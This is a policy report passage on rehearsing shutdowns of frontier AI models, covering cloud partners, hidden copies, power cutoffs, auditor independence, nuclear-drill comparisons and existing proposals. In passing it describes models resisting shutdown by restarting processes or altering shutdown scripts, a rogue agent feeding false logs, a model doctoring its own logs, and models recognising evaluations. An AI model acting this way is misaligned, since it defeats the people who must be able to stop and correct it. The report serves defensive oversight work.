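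A developer may need a cloud company to complete a shutdown, as when Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access. In an exercise, the developer's duty officer should call each cloud partner's night desk with a real request. The partner's engineer would check that the caller is genuine, identify the machines running the model and stop it there. The contract should specify beforehand what proof of identity is enough and how fast the partner must act.

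Users will need a fallback when a model is shut down. When Fable 5 became unavailable, Notion switched its customers' custom agents to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that a fault at a model provider in July caused errors in Copilot's Fable 5 service for four and a half hours, and that users could avoid the errors by selecting another model.

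Both cases are encouraging, but each involved the loss of only one model. If an intruder took over an administrator account that controlled all of a company's models, the company might have to shut them all down. Its customers would then need a competitor's model or a way to work without AI. Customers should test the fallback on their real tasks, because a hospital's software, for example, might accept an older model's answers without anyone noticing that they are worse.

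### Checking that nothing is still running

The shutdown team can't prove from its own dashboard that every copy of the model has been shut down, because a copy missing from the inventory will probably be missing from the dashboard too. Better evidence comes from records the team does not maintain, such as the power each rack of chips draws, the network traffic leaving the data centre, and the cloud partners' billing data. These records also offer some protection against a model that has altered its own logs.

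The organisers could also test the search by hiding harmless jobs that run the model and seeing whether the team finds them. A team whose method misses one running copy in ten would still have a 59 percent chance of finding all of five hidden copies (0.9 to the power of 5), so a perfect score would be weak evidence that the search is thorough. With 20 hidden copies, the chance falls to about 12 percent, and a perfect score would be fairly good evidence that the method misses fewer than one in ten, provided that the hidden copies are as hard to find as real forgotten ones.

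### Bringing the service back

Anthropic restored its models in stages. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, with government approval. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own products on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls, and the copies at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft were to follow as quickly as possible. The new classifier blocked the technique that worried the government in over 99 percent of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests.

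After a loss of control, a better filter might not be enough, because the fault could lie in the model itself. The company might have to return to a checkpoint from before the fault appeared, and it may be hard to tell when that was. Staff could start the model on an isolated system, as in Gruetzemacher's "safe mode", then restore one internal service, and only later restore access for some customers. At each stage they should check that the old passwords still don't work and that no unexpected program has restarted. For a training run, they should also confirm that the model is learning as well as it was before the shutdown.

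The plan should name the person who approves the restart and the evidence that person needs. Preferably, that person should not be a manager whose sales targets are harder to meet while the model is off. A notice on a status page is poor evidence. Netlify marked its incident as resolved on 15 June, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned.

### An illustrative cost and timing

Suppose a developer is training a model on 40,000 accelerators (specialised AI chips) at $3 per chip per hour. A two-hour halt costs 40,000 × 2 × $3 = $240,000. If the last checkpoint is half an hour old and the engineers stop without saving another, repeating the lost work costs 40,000 × 0.5 × $3 = $60,000. The exercise then uses 100,000 accelerator-hours in total, worth $300,000.

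Three dollars an hour is a realistic price to rent an H100, an older but still common Nvidia chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a transaction price of $2.74 for mid-October and a median advertised price of $3.53. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives median H100 prices for November of $3.26 for reserved chips and $3.92 on demand.

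Newer chips cost more to rent. For the B300, Sarı's medians are $5.02 reserved and $9.32 on demand, which would raise the cost of the exercise to $502,000 or $932,000. Those figures may be too high for a frontier developer, because the index leaves out negotiated contracts. A company that owns its chips pays no rent, but it still cannot use them for other work during the exercise.

Even the highest figure is under one percent of $100 million, the computing cost above which the AI Kill Switch Act would cover a system. But the figures exclude staff time, customer refunds, and any problems with the restart, which could cost more than the idle chips.

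The time to full shutdown depends on the slowest channel, because a dangerous model can keep working through any channel that remains open. Suppose a model runs through seven channels: the training run, the research jobs, the internal agents, the company's app, its programming interface and two cloud partners. Six stop within five minutes, but the second cloud partner takes six hours because its night engineer doesn't recognise the caller's authority. The full shutdown therefore takes six hours, although the company could truthfully report an average of 56 minutes, or that six of its seven channels stopped within five minutes.

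The other channels also have to stay off until the last one stops. If the developer resumed training after the planned two hours, the whole model would never be off at once. Keeping the training run stopped from the fifth minute to the end of the sixth hour would cost about $710,000, plus the $60,000 of lost work. A slow partner would more than double the cost of the exercise, which gives the developer a reason to fix the problem before the next one.

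### Why cutting the power is a weak fallback

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the software controls fail, neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity. In their report, published by Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab in October 2026, they treat cutting the power as the last of six responses, after monitoring the system, voluntarily disconnecting it from the network, shutting down the model, shutting down the data centre, and ordering network companies to disconnect the system.

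Officials would first have to find the machines running the rogue system. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could host such a system are smaller, more numerous and less visible than those that could have trained it.

Even at a known site, cutting the grid connection may not stop the machines. Colgan and colleagues describe two recent events in which data centres lost grid power but kept running on on-site backup power. In the summer of 2025, data centres in Loudoun County, Virginia, used backup power for several days after a substation fire, according to Gottlieb's *Data Centers and Outages*. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) reports that 12 data centre projects, with about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, plan to generate most of their own power. At a smaller off-grid site in Virginia, diesel generators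 took over when the gas turbines failed for 24 hours in July.

Colgan and colleagues think that if the companies involved would not act voluntarily, the realistic route to a shutdown would be through the courts, which would cause further delay. Officials might skip legal steps in a civilisational emergency, so the researchers focus on a less extreme case. A mid-sized firm adapts a licensed frontier model for commercial hacking work and runs it in rented data-centre space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospital systems, and gives the firm false logs.

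An exercise at the original developer would help little in this case, because the developer has no operational control over the agent. The data centre's operator would have to practise as well. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off a customer, but a site that only runs a model might be too small to be covered.

Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is also unlikely to work if the agent can move to other computers faster than officials can find it. When it works, it stops everyone else's computers at the site and may destroy evidence held in memory. The researchers criticise current policy proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system instead of how to stop it. They do not propose exercises, but their findings strengthen the case for holding them, because a developer whose software shutdown fails can't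 count on a quick alternative.

### Objections to a live exercise

Live exercises could harm people who depend on the model. A hospital might use it to summarise records, and a mistake during an exercise would be hard to justify when there was no emergency. Developers can schedule exercises for quiet hours, warn critical users and let them test their fallbacks first. They can also argue that services sometimes fail anyway, so a hospital that can't cope with a planned two-hour shutdown isn't ready for an unplanned outage.

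That reply is reasonable but incomplete. A full shutdown would stop every request, whereas most requests still succeeded during Copilot's July outage, when the error rate averaged 1.4 percent and peaked at about 31 percent. A developer may also not know which of its customers are critical. Until it does, it should limit live exercises to internal systems and to services whose users it can identify.

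The cost of interrupting a training run is a weaker objection. A developer could reduce it by stopping just after a checkpoint or during planned maintenance, though the developer would then learn less about an unexpected stop. The more serious concern is that customers may move to a competitor whose service stays on. If a law required every frontier developer to hold the same exercise, no company would lose customers merely for taking part.

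A fast shutdown path could also help an attacker. A criminal might extort a developer by threatening to switch off a model that thousands of businesses use, or an angry employee might switch it off. Control Room's design has a similar drawback, since anyone who disabled that system would also halt the output of OpenAI's research models. These risks come mainly from having a shutdown mechanism. Rehearsing it adds a smaller risk, because more people learn how it works and the after-action report may describe its weak points.

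Developers can limit the danger by requiring two people to approve a full shutdown and by ensuring that the shutdown command can't copy or change the model. AI agents should have no access to the command's code or credentials. Because each extra approval slows the response, one person might be allowed to pause a single service, while a full shutdown needs two. During an exercise, developers could also send a cloud partner a fake order to see whether the night engineer refuses it, since a partner that shuts systems down quickly but doesn't verify who gave the order is a security problem.

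A successful exercise might make people too confident. If the company chooses the date, puts its best engineers on duty and stops a small, well-documented service, it will probably pass. The organisers could instead announce a two-week window and pick the hour themselves, use whoever is on call, and hide copies of the model. They could also have a tester imitate a model resisting shutdown by restarting processes or changing the shutdown script, as models have reportedly done in tests. The tester may still be less inventive than a future model. A pass would therefore show only that these staff, systems and channels worked in that exercise on that date.

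### What the substitutes leave unproved

Developers can avoid much of the disruption by holding a less realistic exercise. They can rehearse on a staging copy, a duplicate of the live system where engineers test changes before releasing them to customers, or they can stop the real service in one region at a time.

| Exercise | What it can show | Objections it eases | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
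| Tabletop | Whether staff know who decides and whom to call | Disruption, cost and most of the misuse risk | Whether any command works |
| Staging copy | Whether the commands work on a similar system | Disruption, most of the cost, and accidents with the live command | Whether the live inventory is complete, and whether partners and fallbacks are ready |
| One region | Whether real machines stop under real traffic | Some of the disruption and cost | Whether all regions can stop together |
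| Full live exercise | Whether every known channel stops | Much of the false confidence | Whether unknown copies exist, and whether a resisting model would stop |

An exercise that shuts down a model in only one region can look successful without testing important parts of a full shutdown. The software that distributes requests may send that region's users to machines elsewhere that run the same model, in which case customers notice nothing. In a full shutdown there would be nowhere to send them, so the exercise has tested neither the customers' fallback nor the company's ability to stop the rerouting.

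Engineers usually keep a staging copy tidy, so it won't contain the forgotten research job or expired permission that would delay a real shutdown. Testing on the copy is still a good way to find broken commands, and a company could do it automatically every week at little cost.

The substitutes don't ease the worry about false confidence, and may make it worse if the developer reports only that it "passed a shutdown exercise". A sensible programme would use tabletop exercises and staging copies often to remove simple faults, and would run regional exercises before any worldwide one. It would still need an occasional live exercise that reaches every channel, including the cloud partners. The developer could start with a newly trained model just before its public release, when the cloud copies are in place but no hospital depends on them yet.

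## Who would witness and judge the exercises

To confirm a developer's claim that a model has stopped, a witness would need independent records, such as power use and cloud billing data, and permission to question the staff on duty. The witness can't rely on the developer's own screens for this.

Outside AI testers seldom get the access they would need to judge a shutdown exercise. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside researchers often share a single connection to a model, with usage limits, and sometimes have days for work that used to take weeks. They could not tell from such a connection whether the model was still running for the company's own researchers.

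### Six possible witnesses

| Candidate | Access it would need | Expertise | Power to act on a failure | Main conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own safety staff or board | Every team's systems, including those outside its usual work | Staff know the systems well; directors usually don't | Can order repairs, unless executives overrule the staff | The company wants to pass |
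| Hired auditor | Live systems, logs and partners' sites, all by contract | Varies by firm | Can refuse to sign off | The developer chooses and pays it |
| State-designated independent verification organization | The same, preferably by law | Vetted by the state | Can recommend repairs | As for a hired auditor, unless the state assigns it |
| State emergency office | The exercise itself, call records and timings | Strong on emergencies, weak on computing clusters | Few powers over developers without a new law | The state benefits from the industry's jobs and taxes |
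| Federal department | Sites and records in every state | Strong on cybersecurity at CISA | Could order and fine under the AI Kill Switch Act | The government buys and promotes the same companies' models |
| National safety institute | Models and internal systems, now mostly voluntary | Strong on how models behave | Little of its own | It needs the developers' goodwill |

A developer's safety staff are well placed to organise the exercises because they know where a forgotten research job might be running, so they could hide test copies better than an outsider could. They would be poor judges, though, because their managers may have promised the board or a regulator that the shutdown works. Directors have more authority, but they usually learn about the company's systems from the executives they are supposed to check.

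Hired auditors could come from several kinds of firm. In September, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that Booz Allen, a defence and technology contractor, was among the many companies already evaluating AI systems for clients. Elon Musk had suggested that American and Chinese developers review each other's models. A rival's engineers would understand a shutdown better than almost anyone, but they would also see the details that the developer most wants to keep from them.

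California's Office of Emergency Services knows how to run an exercise. The state consulted it on the November plan, according to the Governor. The office could judge whether the right people received calls and made decisions in time, but it would need a technical partner to tell whether the machines had stopped, and it might have no right to enter a data centre in Virginia. A federal department could reach sites in every state, but the AI Kill Switch Act provides for an audit only after an emergency order.

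Safety institutes are best placed to judge an exercise in which the model resists, because they already study how models deceive their testers. But developers can usually refuse them access.

No single candidate has all the access, skill and authority needed, so dividing the job is probably the most workable arrangement. A verification organization would measure the shutdown, the emergency office would judge the human response, and a regulator with the power to impose penalties would receive both sets of findings.

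### What makes an auditor dependent

In October 2026, Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI developers so that the developers will keep working with them. The Lost Coast Outpost published the remark in a CalMatters story on the November plan. The remark is credible partly because it reflects badly on Saurous's own profession.

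Lost Coast Outpost's *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure* (2026) reports that evaluators told Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan the same thing. They said they had to be careful "because we want them to let us back in", and she wondered what they were leaving out. Neither account names a finding an auditor softened, and METR has published unwelcome results, such as the vulnerabilities it found in Anthropic's monitoring. But outsiders would rarely learn about a criticism an auditor decided not to make.

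METR says it takes no funding from frontier developers, so the pressure Saurous described can't come only from fees. Auditors also depend on developers for access. Anthropic has proposed that governments fund evaluators directly or arrange a common pool of money, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Either arrangement would help an auditor who fears losing a contract, but the developer could still cut off access.

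Even a nonprofit may need expensive help from the company it is investigating. METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face breach used about $400,000 in OpenAI model credits, supplied free by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). The model METR used came from the same family as one that was involved in the attack. A witness to a shutdown exercise should need much less computing power, since most of the work is reading records and noting times. But the witness should not rely on the developer's model to read those records, because that model might be the one under investigation and is supposed to be shut down during the exercise.

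Personal ties are harder to avoid. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of the breach is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that Christiano joined the board after the investigation had ended. Curi also reported that an Anthropic employee had recently moved to METR. People in the field reply that the field has always been small and that former employees of developers are well suited to evaluating models. Both points are true, and a rule that excluded all former employees might leave nobody who could find a hidden copy. A more practical rule would require witnesses to disclose their ties, exclude anyone with a close relative at the developer, and bar witnesses from working there for a year or two afterwards.

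### Whether the state should assign auditors

California's November report suggests that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, instead of letting AI companies hire them. It also recommends licensing auditors and revoking the licences of those that lose their independence or technical expertise.

Having the state assign auditors would remove their most obvious incentive to be lenient. An auditor that failed a developer would not lose next year's contract, and a developer could not shop around for an easier test. The state could also send one auditor to several companies, which would let it compare their methods.

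Good evidence for this comes from an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, published in 2013 by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who tended to report pollution just under the legal limit when the true level was higher. For some factories, the researchers had auditors assigned at random, paid from a central fund and subject to repeat checks. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment achieved by itself. A pollution reading is also simpler to check than an AI company's inventory.

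The main argument against assignment is that there may be too few auditors to assign. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade groups described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. If only three firms could test a large cluster and two had conflicts, the state would have only one firm to assign. A newly assigned auditor would also have to learn the developer's systems, and might miss a fault that last year's auditor would have noticed. Officials might choose badly, or a hostile administration might choose an auditor to punish a company.

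Assigning auditors for a fixed term would address much of this. An auditor could spend three years with a developer, long enough to learn its systems, with no possibility of renewal. Drawing lots among qualified firms would limit political interference. The law would also have to guarantee access, because a developer could obstruct an assigned auditor as easily as a hired one. An earlier federal draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, as summarised by the committee, would have required developers to give licensed verifiers timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records, and would have let a federal centre refer problems to the Attorney General. Developers would still have chosen which verifier to hire.

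Shutdown tests would be a good place to try assigning auditors. They are short and scheduled, and their main result is the time the shutdown took, which another auditor could check.

### How the United States tests nuclear plants

American nuclear power plants have held witnessed emergency exercises for more than four decades. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the federal government split the judging between two agencies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, judges the operator, and FEMA judges the state and local authorities, which would have to warn and evacuate the people nearby.

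Federal rules require each plant to exercise its emergency plan every two years, normally together with those authorities. The operator writes the scenario and sends it to the NRC at least 60 days in advance. Under changes the NRC made in 2011, the scenarios must vary over an eight-year cycle so that staff don't learn to expect the same ending. They must include an attack on the plant, an emergency that becomes severe very quickly, and one in which little or no radiation escapes.

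Evaluators can measure operators' responses against fixed time limits. Operators must be able to declare an emergency within 15 minutes of the first indications that a preset threshold has been crossed. They then have 15 minutes to notify state and local authorities.

The NRC grades operators on how often they classified emergencies, notified the authorities and recommended protective measures for the public accurately and on time, across two years of drills, exercises and real events. A score of at least 90 percent is green, one from 70 to just under 90 percent is white, and one below 70 percent is yellow. Worse colours bring more inspections.

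After an exercise, the operator critiques its own performance, and NRC inspectors compare that critique with what they saw. The NRC generally does not penalise an operator for a mistake in an exercise if the operator identifies it and arranges to correct it. It treats failing to identify a mistake as more serious than making one. This gives managers a reason to look for faults, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act's 30-day repair clause gives them only a weak one.

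FEMA sorts its findings about the authorities by severity. A Level 1 finding identifies a failure that could cast doubt on whether the authorities can protect the public. They normally have 120 days to correct it, often by repeating that part of the exercise. A Level 2 finding is less serious, and they have more time to correct it. FEMA reports its findings to the NRC, which makes the final decision about the plant. If the NRC concludes that preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and nobody corrects the problem within four months, it must decide whether to shut down the reactor or take other action.

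The operators pay for much of this oversight through federal fees, but they don't choose their inspectors. Anthropic's pooled funding and California's assignment proposal would together create a similar arrangement.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The reactor keeps running during a nuclear exercise, and operators usually respond in a simulator. Plants test the shutdown equipment separately, for example by timing how quickly the control rods enter the core. An AI developer would also need both kinds of test.

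A reactor also stays in one place and changes slowly, so last year's test is still informative. A developer may replace its main model several times in two years and move it to new data centres, so two years would be too long between AI shutdown exercises. Axios reports that AI models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them, so a model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when an inspector is present.

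The outside authorities are also harder to identify for a frontier developer than for a nuclear plant. A plant's emergency zone has a radius of about ten miles, and the counties in it are known. An incident involving a frontier model could affect cloud companies, hospitals and banks in many countries. It could still be useful to have two judges, one for the developer and the other for its cloud partners and the government offices it would call.

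The biggest difference is that a plant operator needs a licence, so the NRC can stop the plant if an exercise reveals a serious failure. Most AI developers need no licence to train or release a model, so a developer could carry on even if a witness found that a shutdown had failed.

Giving an exercise that much legal weight can also let a participant block a project by refusing to take part. In the 1980s Suffolk County and the State of New York refused to take part in emergency planning for the finished Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, and the plant never entered commercial service. If a model couldn't be released without a cloud partner's participation, the partner could similarly block the release, perhaps of a rival's model. The law should therefore require the partner to take part.

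### What the witness should report

A pass or fail would tell a regulator very little. Illinois's SB 315, a frontier AI bill that the state's legislature passed in 2026, offers a better starting point. As the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes it, the yearly auditor's report must set out the method, the information reviewed, any material deviations from the law, the people involved and their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Those items suit any audit. A report on a shutdown exercise should add:

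- the scope: which model, and which training runs, internal agents, public services and cloud copies the exercise covered
- the scenario, who wrote it, how much warning staff had, and which actions they only simulated
- the times of the alarm, the order and the last output in every channel, with the source of each time
- the systems left out, and the reason for leaving each one out
- hidden test copies placed and found, and anything that restarted
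- each fault, how serious it is, who must correct it and by when, and how the witness will check

In the example of the slow cloud partner, the report should state that full shutdown took six hours and list the night engineer's failure to recognise the caller's authority as a serious fault. It might give the developer 30 days to agree with the partner on how callers will identify themselves, and require another night call to test the method. Correcting a less serious fault, such as a slow entry in the call log, might wait until the next exercise.

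The list of systems left out of an exercise deserves as much attention as the timings, because a developer could achieve an excellent time by testing only its best-organized service.

The witness should write the report. The developer should be able to correct factual errors but should not be asked to confirm the findings, a role that FEMA's general exercise doctrine gives to the organization being tested. If the witness and the developer disagree, the report can include both accounts.

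### How much to publish

A full report would be useful to an attacker. It might reveal how a cloud partner verifies a shutdown order, which accounts can stop a model, or where the company keeps its largest clusters. It could also reveal trade secrets, such as how many chips a model needs. Developers also train models on published text, so a detailed account of how testers disguised an exercise could help a later model recognise one.

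Complete secrecy would be worse for everyone except perhaps the developer. Customers could not plan for a shutdown, other companies would repeat the same mistakes, and nobody outside government could tell whether the witness was too lenient. Illinois's SB 315 takes a middle course by letting the state's Attorney General and emergency agency see the audit reports and requiring the company to publish high-level summaries on its website.

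Federal agencies make a similar distinction for nuclear plants. FEMA publishes its reports on emergency exercises, while the NRC withholds most details of mock attacks that test a plant's guards. A shutdown exercise resembles both, so its report needs a public part and a confidential part. The public part could give the date, scope, time to full shutdown, categories of system left out, and number of serious faults still uncorrected after their deadline. The confidential part would give the regulator the commands, credentials, locations and test methods.

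Someone also has to judge which information is confidential. Anthropic's proposal for evaluators, as quoted by the committee, would bar them from disclosing confidential information but otherwise leave them generally free to publish their concerns, including concerns about the developer's conduct. They would also comment on whether the developer's redactions were appropriate. Shutdown witnesses should have the same freedom, so that a developer would find it harder to hide an embarrassing delay by calling it proprietary.

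### The proposals compared

Only California's September 2026 order names an outsider who would verify that the shutdown works, and the order only requested advice on the idea. Several other proposals include an outsider with a different task. "Not specified" in the table means that the public descriptions of a proposal don't cover the point.

| Proposal | What must be stoppable | Must the stop be demonstrated? | How often must it be rehearsed? | Who watches? |
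|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 framework (drill clause dropped) | Not specified | No | Yearly drills recommended | Nobody named |
| Anthropic's 2024 policy | Training runs and access to released models | No | Exercises promised, no interval | Nobody named |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Training and all copies the developer controls | No | No rehearsal | Yearly auditor, with no duty to watch a shutdown |
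| SB 53 (law) | Nothing | No | No rehearsal | Nobody |
| California's September 2026 order (option for study) | Frontier models; scope not specified | Yes | "Ongoing" verification of the switch | Independent verification organization |
| California's November 2026 plan (recommended) | Developers' models; scope not specified | Yes | Not specified | Independent oversight, but no named witness for the shutdown |
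| Illinois SB 315 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Yearly compliance auditor |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | Inference, user access, risky accounts and the system | No | Voluntary standards only | CISA, after an emergency order |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Models under a federal halting order | Not specified | Not specified | Government evaluators on site, with no named shutdown test |
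| FRONTIER Act (updated summary) | Models the government blocks | Not specified | Not specified | Verification organizations, with no named shutdown test |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Release without a licence | Not specified | Not specified | Verification organizations, with no named shutdown test |
| Somani and colleagues | Not specified | No | "Regular" escalation exercises | Nobody named |
| Wasil and colleagues | Development of a dangerous model | No | "Regular" drills, mainly for government | Resident auditors proposed separately |
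| Gekker and colleagues | Not specified | No | Breach exercises, no interval | Government, as organiser |
| Stix and colleagues | Not specified | No | Emergency plans only | Nobody named |
| Gruetzemacher | Processes behind circuit breakers | No | Incident frameworks only | Nobody named |
| *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* | Not specified | No | Regular tabletop simulations | Government agencies take part |
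| Zhang and colleagues | Public and internal access | No | Regular tabletop simulations | Government agencies take part |
| China's National Emergency Response Plan | No AI system named | No | Regular drills by authorities | Authorities run them |
| China's Cybersecurity Law | No AI system named | No | Regular drills for critical operators | Cyberspace Administration coordinates some |
| TC260's emergency guide (voluntary) | The public service, if necessary | No | Drills advised, no interval | Nobody named |
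| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Availability on the EU market | No | No rehearsal | Nobody |
| EU rules under NIS2 | No AI system named | No | Response tests at planned intervals | National authorities supervise |
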